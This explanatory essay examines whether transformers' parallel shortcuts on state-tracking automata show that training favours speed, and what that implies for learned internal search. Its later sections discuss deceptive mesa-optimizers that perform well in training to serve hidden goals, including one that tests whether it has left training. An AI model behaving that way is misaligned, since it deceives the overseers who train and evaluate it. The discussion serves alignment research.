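# Whether transformer shortcut learning is evidence of a speed prior over learned cognition

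## Depth, shortcuts and priors in transformers

A transformer is a neural network that turns a sequence of symbols into predictions by passing it through a fixed stack of layers. Nearly all large language models are transformers. When researchers train transformers to track something that changes, such as the order of a row of objects under repeated swaps, the networks often learn a shallow circuit that handles many changes at once instead of working through them one at a time. Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022) called such circuits shortcuts in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*.

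Some readers take the finding as a sign that training prefers fast computation in general, and infer that trained systems are unlikely to contain a slow internal search for ways to reach a goal. Whether the inference holds depends on why the shortcuts appear, and a preference for speed is only one possible explanation. The network may have too few layers for a slower solution, the slower solution may need too many weights, or gradient descent, the training procedure that repeatedly adjusts a network's weights to reduce its error, may be unable to find it.

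### Layers and the forward pass

A transformer first converts each symbol, or token, into a list of numbers that also encodes the token's position. Each layer then updates these lists in two stages, which *The Transformer Cookbook* (Yang, Watson and colleagues, 2025) defines precisely. The attention stage mixes information between positions by computing, for each position, a weighted sum of what other positions hold. The weights depend on the contents, so attention can pick out a single earlier token or average over all of them. In a language model, a position can draw only on itself and earlier positions. The feedforward stage then applies one small network to each position separately.

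Each stage adds its result to its input through a residual connection. A layer whose stages all produce zero therefore passes its input on unchanged, so a network with more layers than a task needs can leave the extra ones idle. Each layer has its own weights and applies them at every position.

A forward pass is one run of the input through all the layers, and it produces one prediction per position. Within a layer, the transformer can process all positions at the same time, but the layers must run in order because each needs the output of the one below. The number of layers therefore sets the serial depth of a forward pass, which is the length of the longest chain of operations in which each must wait for the one before.

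Width and context length hardly matter by comparison. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, estimate the serial depth of a standard transformer, in elementary operations, as roughly

L × (4⌈log₂ d⌉ + ⌈log₂ S⌉ + 17)

where L is the number of layers, d the width (how many numbers each position holds) and S the length of the input. The logarithms come from addition: a machine that adds numbers in pairs, then adds the results in pairs, needs only about log₂ n rounds for n numbers. With a width of 4,096 and an input of 131,072 tokens, the formula gives 82 operations per layer. An input eight times as long brings that to 85. Twice as many layers, on the other hand, means twice the depth. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, calculated upper bounds for Google's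 Gemma 3 models and got 4,490 for the version with 1 billion parameters and 11,662 for the one with 27 billion. The larger model has 27 times the parameters and about 2.6 times the depth.

Inputs can now be millions of tokens long, while even large models have only around a hundred layers. An algorithm that needs one layer per token therefore runs out of layers after about a hundred tokens. *The Topological Trouble With Transformers* (Mozer, Siddiqui and Liu, 2026) describes a state that moves up the stack with every input until it comes out at the top. A single pass through an ordinary transformer is limited to its fixed number of layers. To get more serial steps, a model can write intermediate results out as tokens and read them back (a chain of thought), or an engineer can run the same layers repeatedly (a looped transformer).

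### Parity and shuffled objects

State tracking means computing the current state of a system from a sequence of changes to it. Mozer and colleagues write it as s_t = f(s_{t−1}, x_t), where the new state s_t depends on the old state s_{t−1} and the latest input x_t.

Parity is the task of deciding whether a string of bits contains an odd number of ones. The state is a single bit, and every 1 in the input flips it. *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers* (Kozachinskiy, Steifer and Wałęga, 2026) notes that flipping any one bit of the input changes the answer, so a network must use every bit.

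The other task is to track the order of objects through a series of rearrangements. The result depends on the sequence of the moves. Swapping the first two objects in A B C and then the last two gives B C A, while making the same swaps in the opposite order gives C A B. Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) chose this task in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* as a model for state tracking in general, because with five or more objects many other tracking problems can be translated into it.

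To find the parity of the eight bits 1 0 1 1 0 1 1 0, the step-by-step method starts with the first bit and combines it with the others one at a time, from left to right. The running parity starts at 1 and then becomes 1, 0, 1, 1, 0, 1, 1. Each of these seven updates depends on the result of the one before. The final 1 correctly means "odd", since the string has five ones.

The pairing method splits the string into four neighbouring pairs and finds the parity of each: 1, 0, 1, 1. It combines those into two results, 1 and 0, and then combines these into 1, reaching the same answer in three levels. Both methods perform seven combinations (4 + 2 + 1 for pairing), so in this example pairing reduces serial depth but not total computation.

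The gap in depth widens quickly. A string of 1,024 bits takes 1,023 serial updates or ten levels of pairing.

Pairing also works for shuffled objects, even though the order of the moves matters, because neighbouring moves can merge into one whatever the starting order. For example, "swap the first two, then swap the last two" has the same effect on three objects as "send the first object to the end". A network that works this way stores rearrangements in its middle layers, and the actual order of the objects appears only once a merged rearrangement covers every move from the start. Marchetti, Kunin and colleagues (2026) analyse tasks of this type more generally in *Sequential Group Composition*. A recurrent network, which carries a state from one input to the next, can combine k items in k steps, and a layered network can do it in about log₂ k layers. Width can substitute for depth, but the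 two-layer networks in their analysis needed a width that grows exponentially with k.

Parity happens to allow an even shallower solution. Attention can average the bits. Multiplying that average by the string's length gives the number of ones, and the feedforward stage can then work out whether that number is odd. Liu and colleagues fit this into one layer, using a feedforward stage that grows with the input. Kozachinskiy and colleagues proved that no single-layer transformer of fixed size computes parity at every length, so two layers are the minimum at fixed size.

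### Two meanings of "shortcut"

Pairing and counting are parallel shortcuts. They give exactly the same answers as the step-by-step method, but their serial depth grows much more slowly than the input. Liu and colleagues define shortcuts by depth alone, then exclude uninteresting cases, such as an enormous lookup table, by requiring the network to be reasonably narrow.

Elsewhere in machine learning, "shortcut" means a statistical shortcut, a rule that works on the training data because of some correlation and fails when the data change. For example, if every training string for parity happened to end in a bit equal to the correct answer, a network that used only the last bit would score perfectly in training but would be right half the time on random strings.

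Only the parallel shortcut is evidence about speed versus faithful step-by-step work. The last-bit rule is also fast, but its advantage comes from solving an easier problem. A network can also fall between the two. If it counts ones but has learned which counts are odd only for the counts it met in training, it will fail on unusual strings. Liu and colleagues concluded that a partly learned parallel shortcut can turn into a statistical one in this way. Zhang and Li (2026), in *Tracking States or Tracking Cosets?*, found another intermediate case. Some of their transformers worked out which broad class the answer belonged to and then guessed almost evenly among its members. For example, five objects have 120 possible orders, half reached by an even number of swaps and half by an odd number. A network that tracked only whether the number of swaps was even or odd would name the right order one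 time in 60.

### Priors and internal search

Many different algorithms can fit the same training data, and inductive bias is whatever makes training pick one over the others. *Deep Learning in Astrophysics* (2025) traces this definition to the computer scientist Tom Mitchell in 1980. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020) uses the term more broadly, to cover everything that makes a solution learnable or easy to learn. On this account, the architecture, data, loss function and optimisation method jointly determine the inductive bias.

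A speed prior is an inductive bias towards solutions that need less computation. The claim is incomplete without a measure of computation, since the eight-bit example gives different results for serial depth and total operations. Formal versions exist for idealised computers, but *getting up to speed on the speed prior in 2022*, a post on the forum LessWrong, says it is unclear how directly they apply to neural networks.

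A simplicity prior is an inductive bias towards solutions with a short description. *Solomonoff induction* (2026) observes that any method of prediction favours short descriptions in *some* language, so a claim about a simplicity prior has to specify the language. "Simple" could mean few lines of code or few distinct weights in a transformer, and an algorithm that is short in one sense can be long in the other.

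Internal search is computation in which a network generates candidate actions or plans, evaluates them against a goal and selects among them. Good performance alone does not show that a network computes its answers this way. Published findings are mixed. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) cites evidence of learned look-ahead in a chess network and of planning in networks that play the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, but also a study in which networks did arithmetic with a collection of rules of thumb.

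A mesa-optimizer is a trained model that itself runs an optimization process, such as internal search, with an objective of its own. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) introduced the term in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. They worried that a mesa-optimizer's objective might differ from the one the developers trained for, and that the difference might show only in new situations.

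### What would count as a preference

Imagine a network that has learned eight-bit parity by pairing. Why did it not learn the bit-by-bit solution?

The network may be too shallow for the sequential solution. At one update per layer, that solution needs seven layers, so a five-layer network can implement pairing but not the sequential alternative. No change to the training method would alter that, so the outcome is not evidence of what training favours.

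It may fit, and training may still fail to find it. A twelve-layer network could perform all seven updates and leave five layers idle. But gradient descent improves a network through small changes, and Hubinger and colleagues point out that such a process can miss a good algorithm if the partly built versions of it perform badly. Parity shows how this happens. A network that has handled six of the eight bits correctly still does no better than chance on random strings, because the other two can flip the result. (Training that also scores the running answer after every bit does reward partial progress.)

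In the remaining case, the model can represent the sequential solution and training could find it, but training produces the shortcut anyway. Only this case shows a preference. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) makes the same general distinction, between restricting the solutions a model can represent and favouring some of those that fit the data equally well. Solutions that training cannot find are harder to distinguish from those it does not favour, since a solution that training reaches one time in a thousand is hard to classify. A useful test would be to start a network at the sequential solution and see whether further training moves it to the shortcut.

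Li and colleagues looked for signs of step-by-step simulation in trained language models and found none, even where the models could in theory have implemented it. Lack of capacity does not explain the result in those models, but training may have been either unable to reach the sequential solution or biased against it. Even if there was a bias, it may not have been towards speed. Each layer of a transformer has its own weights, so a sequential solution has to store its update rule again in every layer that uses it. A bias towards compact weights could therefore produce the same shortcut as a bias towards low serial depth.

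These differences determine what the shortcuts imply about internal search. Hubinger and colleagues hypothesised that a penalty on computing time would discourage mesa-optimizers and a penalty on description length would encourage them. Search can be described briefly but takes a lot of computation to run, so a time penalty favours working out good heuristics during training. If parity networks take shortcuts because of a general speed prior, that prior should also discourage search. But if they take shortcuts to save weights, the shortcuts might even be evidence of a pressure towards search.

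Limited depth supports a narrower prediction. Brown-Cohen and colleagues argue that a network of limited depth would struggle to do much planning within a single forward pass. This limit loosens once the model can write out its reasoning or loop its layers. Limited depth also restricts some kinds of search more than others. Scoring a thousand candidate moves in parallel takes a lot of computation but little serial depth, while following one line of play through fifty dependent moves may take a lot of depth.

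## How transformers learned to simulate automata in few layers

All four explanations try to account for a finding that Liu and colleagues presented in a talk at ICLR, a major machine-learning conference. They asked whether a transformer with far fewer layers than its input has tokens can reproduce a step-by-step loop exactly, and whether ordinary training finds weights that do so.

### Semiautomata and the definition of a shortcut

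They used semiautomata, which are state-tracking problems with a finite set of states Q, a finite set of input symbols Σ and a transition function δ, which gives the next state for every combination of state and symbol:

q_t = δ(q_{t−1}, σ_t)

Parity, a memory unit and a Rubik's Cube are all examples of semiautomata. The memory unit holds the last value that a "write" symbol put there, and a "do nothing" symbol does not change it. For the Rubik's Cube, the symbols are face turns and the states are sticker arrangements. To simulate a semiautomaton at length T, a network must produce the correct state after each of T symbols, for every possible sequence.

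The sequential solution takes T layers for an input of length T. Liu and colleagues define a shortcut as a family of networks, one for each T, with depth o(T), meaning that the depth divided by T approaches zero as T grows. A solution with T/2 layers is not a shortcut, because its depth still grows in proportion to T.

The researchers excluded lookup tables by focusing on shortcuts whose width grows at most polynomially with T and the numbers of states and possible symbols. Without that limit, ten layers could process an input of 100 symbols if each layer looked up the combined effect of ten. Each table would need 2¹⁰ = 1,024 entries for two possible symbols and more than a billion for eight.

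### Composing functions in a tree

Every semiautomaton has such a shortcut, which generalizes the pairing method. Each symbol defines a function from old states to new ones, which the network can store as a list. With three states, the list [1 1 2] means that states 1 and 2 both lead to state 1, and state 3 leads to state 2. Applying two functions in a row gives another function, whose list is the same length. Unlike a rearrangement of objects, these functions can lose information, as [1 1 2] does, but the method still works.

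In the first layer, each position uses attention to fetch the function from one place back, and the feedforward stage composes it with the position's own function. The second layer fetches from two places back, the third from four, and layer l from 2^(l−1). The span each position covers doubles with every layer, so it reaches the start of a sequence of length T after ⌈log₂ T⌉ layers. Applying the combined function to the starting state then gives the current state. A sequence of 100 symbols needs seven layers, and one of a million needs 20.

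In the version that Liu and colleagues prove correct, each layer has two attention heads (parallel attention computations), 2|Q| + 2 numbers per position, and a feedforward width of |Q|² + |Q|. None of these grows with T.

### Parity in one layer

Parity needs even less depth, because a single layer can count the ones by averaging the bits. Averaging the first t bits would divide the count by t, which changes with position, so Liu and colleagues place a padding symbol at the start to keep the divisor constant. At position t, the padding gets (2T − t)/2T of the attention and each of the t bits gets 1/2T, so the result at every position is the number of ones so far divided by 2T.

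For the string 1 0 1 1 0 1 1 0, with T = 8, attention produces 2/16 after three bits and 5/16 after all eight. The feedforward stage then maps 2/16 to "even" and 5/16 to "odd" using a lookup table with an independent entry for each possible count, so the stage's width grows with T. A feedforward stage built from sine functions would not need the table, because parity repeats every two counts, but standard transformers do not use sine functions there.

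The same circuit counts modulo any number n, with a larger table.

### Counters, memories and walls

Counting alone can't simulate an automaton when the order of its inputs matters, but several counters in sequence often can. In slides for a talk on the paper, Liu and colleagues give the example of a car on a circular road with four places, numbered 0 to 3. The car has two commands, "drive one place" and "turn around". Their order matters because driving and then turning around leaves the car in a different place than turning around and then driving.

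Two counters are still enough. The car's direction depends only on whether it has turned an even or odd number of times, which is a parity problem. Once the network has computed the direction at every step, it can mark each drive as +1 or −1, and the car's position is the sum of these marks modulo 4. If the car starts at 0 and receives three drives, a turn, two drives, two turns and a drive, the marks add up to 3 − 2 − 1 = 0, so the car ends where it began, facing the other way. The paper's general construction uses four layers for this car, one for each counter and two for translating the commands back and forth, whether there are ten commands or ten thousand.

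Kenneth Krohn and John Rhodes proved in 1965 that every finite semiautomaton breaks down into simpler parts, much as every whole number breaks down into primes. The parts are memory units and simple groups, which are systems of reversible changes that do not split any further. They form a cascade, in which each part can use the states of earlier parts but not later ones. A semiautomaton is solvable if all its reversible parts are modular counters. One transformer layer can run a counter, or it can run a memory unit by attending to the most recent "write" symbol. A stack of these layers can therefore simulate any solvable semiautomaton. Its depth is O(|Q|² log |Q|), where |Q| is the number of states, and does not depend on the input length T.

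The price is width. The number of values per position can grow exponentially with the number of states (as 2^O(|Q| log |Q|)), and the feedforward width can reach

|Q|^O(2^|Q|) + 2^O(|Q| log |Q|) · T

which is doubly exponential in the number of states. Constant depth is also not always low depth. The explicit upper bound in the proof, 3|Q|² log₂|Q| + 7|Q|, comes to 124 layers for an arbitrary solvable semiautomaton with four states, while the tree needs seven at length 100. Many particular tasks, like the car, need far fewer layers than the bound. Shuffles of five objects are not solvable, and for such tasks constant depth is impossible at polynomial width if a standard conjecture about circuits holds.

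The gridworld task can be solved with far fewer layers than the general bounds give. An agent on a line of n cells moves left or right unless a wall at either end blocks it. Liu and colleagues found a solution that takes two transformer layers for any n and T, even though it seems impossible to tell whether a move hits a wall without knowing the previous position, which would force a step-by-step calculation.

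Suppose an agent starts in cell 0 of a row of four cells, numbered 0 to 3, and makes the moves L R L L R R R R L L. One attention layer adds up the moves as if there were no walls, giving the running totals −1, 0, −1, −2, −1, 0, 1, 2, 1, 0. The other layer scans back from the end until it has covered as many different totals as there are cells. Here it covers the last six totals, which include −1, 0, 1 and 2. The agent's most recent contact with a wall came at the highest or lowest total in this stretch, whichever occurred last. Here that is the high of 2, after the eighth move, so the agent was at the right-hand wall, in cell 3. The total has since fallen by two, so the agent is now in cell 1. The feedforward stage can keep both its depth and width small only if it can take the maximum of many numbers in one operation. Otherwise, it needs either a number of internal layers that grows with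 log n or a width that can grow exponentially with n.

### What training found

To test whether training produces such solutions, Liu and colleagues trained transformers modelled on GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, on 19 semiautomata. These included counters modulo 2 to 8, circular roads with three and four places, shuffles of four and five objects, nested brackets and two gridworlds. The networks had 1 to 16 layers, eight attention heads per layer and a width of 512.

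In training, the networks received random sequences of 100 symbols and had to give the state after each symbol. Training used at most 5 million sequences out of more than 10³⁰ possible ones, so memorising them could not produce a high score on new ones. On every task, the best of 20 training runs got more than 99% of the states right on new sequences of the same length and kind, given enough layers. The results for six of the tasks, as percentages of correct states, show how much depth and luck mattered:

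| Task | States | Best run, 2 layers | Best run, 8 layers | Median run, 8 layers | Best run, 16 layers | Median run, 16 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gridworld with nine cells | 9 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Parity | 2 | 99.8 | 99.7 | 84.9 | 100 | 99.3 |
| Car on a four-place road | 8 | 98.0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Shuffles of four objects | 24 | 17.6 | 72.5 | 43.6 | 99.9 | 97.8 |
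| Even shuffles of five objects | 60 | 23.1 | 100 | 99.4 | 100 | 100 |
| All shuffles of five objects | 120 | 11.8 | 51.8 | 37.6 | 99.9 | 99.1 |

The order of difficulty roughly follows the theory. Tasks that need only memory were the easiest, and large systems in which order matters needed the most layers. The full five-object shuffle first passed 99% accuracy at 13 layers. One exception is the even shuffles of four objects, which took ten layers to pass 99%, while the even shuffles of five objects, which include them as a special case, took seven. Liu and colleagues suggest that the larger task may have been easier to learn because each of its labels carries more information.

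The depth at which training succeeded also differs from the depth at which a solution exists. The tree construction can solve any of the 19 tasks at this length with seven layers, although its feedforward stages are slightly deeper than GPT-2's. But trained networks with eight layers did badly on shuffles of four objects.

Training was unstable throughout. Runs that differed only in their random starting point ended with very different results, and some lost accuracy they had already gained. On a task with three parity bits to track in parallel, the best ten-layer run scored 100%, but the best sixteen-layer run scored only 80.6%. The deeper network could still represent the ten-layer solution by leaving six layers idle, so the drop must come from training. Training was also unstable in *Investigating Shortcuts to Automata in Gridworld*, a follow-up project in which the error sometimes jumped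 and never recovered. The project proposes that one wrong state early in a sequence makes all the later ones confidently wrong, and the resulting huge error distorts the next weight update.

Liu and colleagues looked for clues to the algorithm in the attention patterns of a four-layer network that had learned the nine-cell gridworld. In the first layer, attention was spread evenly over all earlier positions, as a running total requires. In the last layer, some heads concentrated on the most recent contact with the left or right wall and put no weight on anything earlier. Both patterns match the two-layer construction. According to their slides, the network had solved the gridworld before the researchers found a shallow solution.

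The follow-up project tested the match more strictly with causal scrubbing, which replaces a network's internal values with values from other inputs that should be interchangeable if a proposed explanation is right. By this test, some gridworld networks implemented versions of the construction. But the internal structure varied greatly with the architecture and training settings, so networks don't all learn the same solution to the gridworld.

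### Unusual counts, longer sequences and missing labels

Liu and colleagues compared the transformers with LSTMs, a type of recurrent network designed to process its input one step at a time. The LSTMs had one layer and a state of 128 numbers.

One comparison gave the models less information in training. When the labels showed only part of the state, such as one object's place in a shuffle of five, the best transformers still scored at least 99.6% on sequences of 40 symbols. When some labels were left out altogether, the transformers' accuracy on the full five-object shuffle fell as the labels became sparser, but their accuracy on parity held up. The LSTMs stayed at 100% on both tasks.

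The researchers trained transformers and LSTMs to compute the parity of 40-bit strings in which each bit was equally likely to be 0 or 1, then varied the share of ones in the test strings from 5% to 95%. The transformers' accuracy fell sharply as the share moved away from one half, while the LSTMs made no errors. The transformers were least accurate on strings whose number of ones had been rare in training.

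A network that counts ones would fail in this way. An LSTM tracking parity only has to distinguish two states, and both occur constantly in training. The counting circuit needs the correct parity for each of the 41 possible counts in a 40-bit string, and it can only learn this for counts that appear in training. With fair coin flips, a 40-bit string contains 36 or more ones about once in 11 million tries, so a training run of 5 million strings will probably never include one, yet 36 is the average count when 90% of the bits are ones.

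The count is a variable that the task does not contain, and Liu and colleagues describe the network as having "hallucinated" it. They also noticed that low counts caused more errors than high ones. In training, low counts occur mostly near the start of a string, and the networks seem to have learned this association. Randomly shifting the position codes during training greatly improved accuracy on low counts.

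This brittleness comes from counting rather than from parallel computation in general. A tree that computes parity handles only two functions, "flip" and "keep", and both would appear in any training set. The researchers mention the tree construction as a possible route to shortcuts that still work when the data changes.

Longer sequences caused similar failures. Transformers trained on 40 symbols quickly lost accuracy on parity and bracket sequences of up to 128 symbols, while the LSTMs remained perfect. This was partly because the transformers had not been trained on the later position codes. Randomly shifting the position codes or removing them helped substantially, but neither made the transformers as accurate as the LSTMs. Testing does not always expose this weakness. In their slides, Liu and colleagues report 100% accuracy for a simple memory unit on 100,000 sequences at each of nine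 mixes of symbols, but the network still failed on longer inputs.

### Restoring the steps with a scratchpad

Liu and colleagues then tried to make transformers work step by step by giving them a scratchpad, an early form of chain of thought. In the training text, the correct state follows each symbol: σ₁, q₁, σ₂, q₂ and so on. At test time, the network outputs its predicted state after each symbol and receives that prediction as input for the next step. Each prediction then requires only one update, although the whole sequence requires T updates.

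The scratchpad alone did not improve performance on longer sequences. A network can ignore the written states and still compute everything from the symbols. The researchers therefore added a recency bias, a preference for attending to nearby tokens, so that the latest symbol and state dominated. With both changes, the transformers reached perfect accuracy on longer sequences and on strings with unusual proportions of ones. However, they lost the shortcut's speed advantage because they had to produce the states one at a time.

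The failure of the scratchpad alone is relevant to whether training prefers shortcuts. When the previous state is written next to the current symbol, even a shallow network can implement the step-by-step rule, yet training apparently found a different solution. Saving serial depth probably doesn't explain this, because each forward pass runs through the same layers whichever rule the network uses. Standard attention also starts with no preference for nearby tokens, which may make the step-by-step rule harder to find. The researchers inferred from the network's poor results on longer sequences that it had bypassed the scratchpad, but they did not trace its internal computation.

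### Sixteen layers for a hundred symbols

Liu and colleagues interpreted only a few simple models, and they do not claim that their networks implement the constructions in the proofs. They also did not try to distinguish logarithmic depth from constant depth, which would require comparing many lengths. Their slides include a counterexample in which a network that had learned one of the car tasks did not track the parity of the turns, although the two-counter solution would. Later studies examined the learned algorithms in more detail, and Mozer and colleagues list a form of the tree method among those found.

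The main experiments show that the networks worked in parallel. A 16-layer network that processed one symbol per layer would get the first 16 of 100 states right and do no better than chance on the rest. It would score about 17% on the full five-object shuffle, where the best network scored 99.9%. To cover 100 symbols in 16 layers, a network has to combine more than six per layer on average.

By the same arithmetic, the sequential solution would have taken about 100 layers, so none of these networks could have carried it out in a single forward pass. The successful networks would therefore have been parallel whatever training favours. Marchetti and colleagues said in 2026 that it was still an open question when training favours algebraic shortcuts over sequential or tree-like composition. *Learning through Internalization* (2026) raises the related question of whether a shallow transformer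 can learn to do without T written steps, or whether it needs about T layers to begin with.

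## The view that shortcuts show a speed prior

A 16-layer network cannot work through 100 symbols at one symbol per layer. On the speed-prior view, training would have produced a shortcut even if the network had more layers, because training favours solutions that need less computation. The same bias would make internal search less likely in models trained for other purposes. The speed prior began in the theory of computation as a way to choose between programs that produce the same output.

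### Program length and running time

Suppose that several programs all print the same string x. Solomonoff's prior, the standard simplicity prior for programs, gives each of them a weight of 2^(−|p|), where |p| is the length of program p in bits. Each additional bit halves the weight, and running time makes no difference. Leonid Levin's measure, known as Kt, adds the logarithm of the running time and takes the lowest total among all programs that print x:

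Kt(x) = min [ |p| + log₂ t(p, x) ]

Here t(p, x) is the number of steps that p takes to print x. Doubling the running time carries the same penalty as making the program one bit longer.

In 2002 Jürgen Schmidhuber turned a similar trade-off into a probability distribution, the Speed Prior. He described it in *The New AI* as resting on the fastest way of describing an object instead of the shortest. Its definition uses a procedure called FAST, which works in phases. In phase i, FAST runs every program of up to i bits for 2^(i−|p|) steps, so a program gets half as many steps as one that is a bit shorter. The prior is

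S(x) = Σᵢ 2^(−i) Σₚ 2^(−|p|)

where the inner sum covers the programs that print x in phase i. Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, showed that each program contributes 2^(−2|p|) / t(p, x), up to a constant factor. Program length therefore counts twice, once through the phase in which the program finishes and once through its own weight. They also proposed a variant in which length counts once, as it does in Levin's measure.

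The difference can reverse a comparison. The costs below are in bits, and each additional bit halves a program's weight:

| | Short, slow program | Longer, fast program |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 20 bits | 40 bits |
| Running time | 2³⁰ steps (about a billion) | 2⁵ steps (32) |
| Cost by length alone | 20 | 40 |
| Cost by Levin's measure | 20 + 30 = 50 | 40 + 5 = 45 |
| Cost under Schmidhuber's prior | 40 + 30 = 70 | 80 + 5 = 85 |

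Levin's measure favors the fast program by five bits, or a factor of 32, but Schmidhuber's prior favors the slow one by 15 bits, even though it takes more than 30 million times as long. Schmidhuber's prior would favor the fast program only if the slow one needed more than 2⁴⁵ (about 35 trillion) steps.

Schmidhuber's distribution still has two properties that, according to Filan and colleagues, justify the name. First, the total probability of all strings that no program can print within t steps is at most inversely proportional to t. Second, as a sequence grows, programs whose running time grows faster than that of a known fast program lose their influence. The second property concerns the long run, so a short, slow program can still outweigh faster ones on any particular string.

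These definitions also assume a machine that performs one step at a time, so running time does not separate serial depth from total computation. Computing parity in pairs would not save such a machine any time, because it would still have to perform all the combinations. To explain parallel shortcuts, a speed prior has to favour low serial depth in particular.

### Doing the work in training

In *Risks from Learned Optimization*, where they suggested that a time penalty would discourage mesa-optimizers, Hubinger and colleagues also described a simple model of when training would produce search in the first place. Training has a budget of P bits of optimization, where one bit is enough to halve the set of options. The environment contains N situations, each of which needs its own policy. A trained model can perform x bits of search in whatever situation it meets, but building that ability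 uses up f(x) bits of the budget. The rest of the budget goes on heuristics and has to cover all N situations, so the total optimization per situation is

(P − f(x)) / N + x

The total is highest when one more bit of search would take N bits of training, where N is the number of situations. More search is therefore worth building only while each additional bit takes fewer than ten bits of training if there are ten situations, or fewer than a million if there are a million. Diverse environments favour search because a search ability works in every situation, while heuristics have to cover each one separately.

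A speed prior would push the other way by putting a price on x itself. The model has no such price, so it cannot tell how strong a speed prior would have to be to outweigh a diverse environment. Hubinger and colleagues called it a toy model with questionable assumptions. They labelled as speculative their conjecture that neither the smallest nor the shallowest Boolean circuit for a problem can be a mesa-optimizer. (A Boolean circuit is a loop-free network of simple logic gates.)

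### The debate about minimal circuits

The conjecture goes back to Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher. In *Open question* (2018), he asked whether the smallest circuit that solves a problem could be a "daemon", an agent that solves the problem only because this serves its own goals. He suspected that it could not, because a daemon has to work out whether it should predict well, and a circuit that predicted well without this reasoning would solve the same problem with fewer gates.

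This is only an intuition. The natural way to prove it would be to take any circuit that contains a daemon and construct a smaller one without it. But the daemon's reasoning could be cryptographically scrambled into the rest of the circuit, in which case no efficient procedure could construct the smaller circuit, even if it exists.

Hubinger (2019) argued in *Are minimal circuits deceptive?* that the smallest circuit may contain learned search. Suppose the fastest way to handle a whole family of tasks, such as "classify this image using these training examples", is to train a model on the examples and then run it. Suppose also that on at least one of these tasks the training produces a deceptive model, one that generalizes in a harmful way. Combining the tasks gives a single large task that begins by drawing one of them. The smallest circuit for the large task has to do the same training,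 so it also produces the deceptive model when that case comes up.

The argument depends on the difference between a search that is fast and a search that finds fast models. Someone in a hurry takes the first workable plan instead of looking for the one that is quickest to carry out. A fast search over models would stop at one that is easy to find, which will often be simple. A speed prior on the outer circuit could therefore act as a simplicity prior on the models it finds.

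One commenter pointed out that the formal proof never uses the assumption about search or any property of deception. It shows only that a fault in the smallest circuit for a set of tasks can also appear in the smallest circuit for a single task. The argument therefore depends on whether there are tasks that are solved fastest by learning.

Another commenter doubted it, arguing that people use machine learning because they cannot write down a good policy directly, but a circuit that already contained the policy would not need to learn it. A circuit for several tasks could identify the task and then run the matching policy. Hubinger answered that stored policies take up more gates with each added task, while a learning algorithm needs about the same amount of computation per problem, so with enough tasks learning requires less computation. He gave the example of finding the lowest point of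 an arbitrary bowl-shaped function, where he would expect something like gradient descent to be the fastest method.

Hubinger's answer works better for circuit size than for depth. A huge table of stored answers needs many gates, but looking up an answer takes few serial steps, whereas each step of gradient descent must wait for the previous one. If parallel shortcuts reflect a speed prior, that prior penalizes depth, and the argument for learned search is relatively weak under such a prior.

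### Adding simplicity

Training may also favour simple solutions. *The Speed + Simplicity Prior is probably anti-deceptive* (2022), an anonymous post, argues that the two preferences together would work against deception. It compares three mesa-optimizers:

- The honest one stores an approximation of the goal it is trained for and searches for ways to achieve it.
- The simple deceptive one stores only a very short goal of its own. In every episode it has to work out that doing well in training will help it later, and also what the training rewards.
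- The fast deceptive one stores both goals, together with a test for whether it has left training. For example, it might check whether the factors of a certain very large number are known.

The fast deceptive design is slightly longer and slightly slower than the honest one, so the prior favors the honest one. The simple deceptive design is shorter than the honest one but slower. Which of these two the prior favors depends on whether it penalizes storing a fact more than deriving it again each time.

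The post's author guesses that storing a fact takes less computation than searching for it, because a search also has to consider wrong candidates. As evidence, the author cites chess programs, where a few years of better heuristics help as much as an exponential increase in computing power. The author calls this intuition vague.

Levin's measure can instead favor the deceptive design. Suppose a non-deceptive model uses 50 bits to store the training goal, while a deceptive model derives the goal afresh and runs a thousand times slower. Levin's measure uses the logarithm of running time, so the delay adds only about ten bits, and the deceptive design wins by about 40 bits. Schmidhuber's prior would widen the margin because it counts length twice. The argument therefore requires a much heavier penalty on time than the classic formulas provide.

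Hubinger (2022), in *Musings on the Speed Prior*, points out that an extreme speed prior favours a lookup table that memorises the training data. Even a moderate one can favour rules that work only under training conditions. He imagines modelling bouncing balls in a box, where each ball collides only with its neighbours during training. Checking only neighbours for collisions is faster than checking every pair, but it fails once the balls mix.

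Hubinger also noted that memory weakens the argument that a speed prior makes deception less likely, since a model that can store information between episodes has to work out the training goal only once. He still thought favouring speed would probably make systems safer overall, though it might reduce their performance.

Even if the argument against deception succeeds, it does not show that training avoids search. All three designs use the same search routine, and the design the argument favors is also a mesa-optimizer. The speed prior in the anonymous post also has a different origin. Networks run for a fixed number of layers, so in the post the pressure comes from developers limiting how much computation they pay for, while the argument from shortcuts requires a preference for speed within training itself.

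### The inference in five steps

Put together, the case against internal search runs as follows:

1. Transformers trained on state tracking learn parallel shortcuts.
2. They do so because training favours solutions with low serial depth.
3. The same bias operates in large models and on other kinds of task.
4. Internal search needs more serial depth than heuristics that perform equally well in training.
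5. Training is therefore unlikely to produce models that rely on internal search.

None of the researchers in this debate asserts the whole argument. Liu and colleagues supply the first premise with their experiments on automata. Hubinger and colleagues come close to the fourth, but they only hypothesize about what a time penalty would do and don't claim that ordinary training applies one. Christiano supplies an intuition about the smallest circuits, but in the same post he says that almost all realistic learning procedures have a strong simplicity prior, which is why he thought his question had little intrinsic importance.

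The argument depends mostly on the second and third premises, because they extend a result about small networks to training in general. A comment under *getting up to speed on the speed prior in 2022* comes closest to asserting them. The commenter suggested that gradient descent on deep networks already has a "minimal depth inductive bias" and listed three studies as evidence. They proposed studying the mechanism behind the bias in order to adjust how strongly a network favours speed. They did not mention automata or conclude that models lack internal search.

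### Evidence that deep networks stay shallow

The speed-prior view predicts that a network with more layers than it needs will leave many of them idle. Galanti, Galanti and Ben-Shaul tested this in classifiers in *On the Implicit Bias Towards Minimal Depth of Deep Neural Networks* (2022). In the later layers of a classifier, the representations of each class tend to cluster tightly. They defined effective depth as the first layer where this happens, because the classes are already well separated by then.

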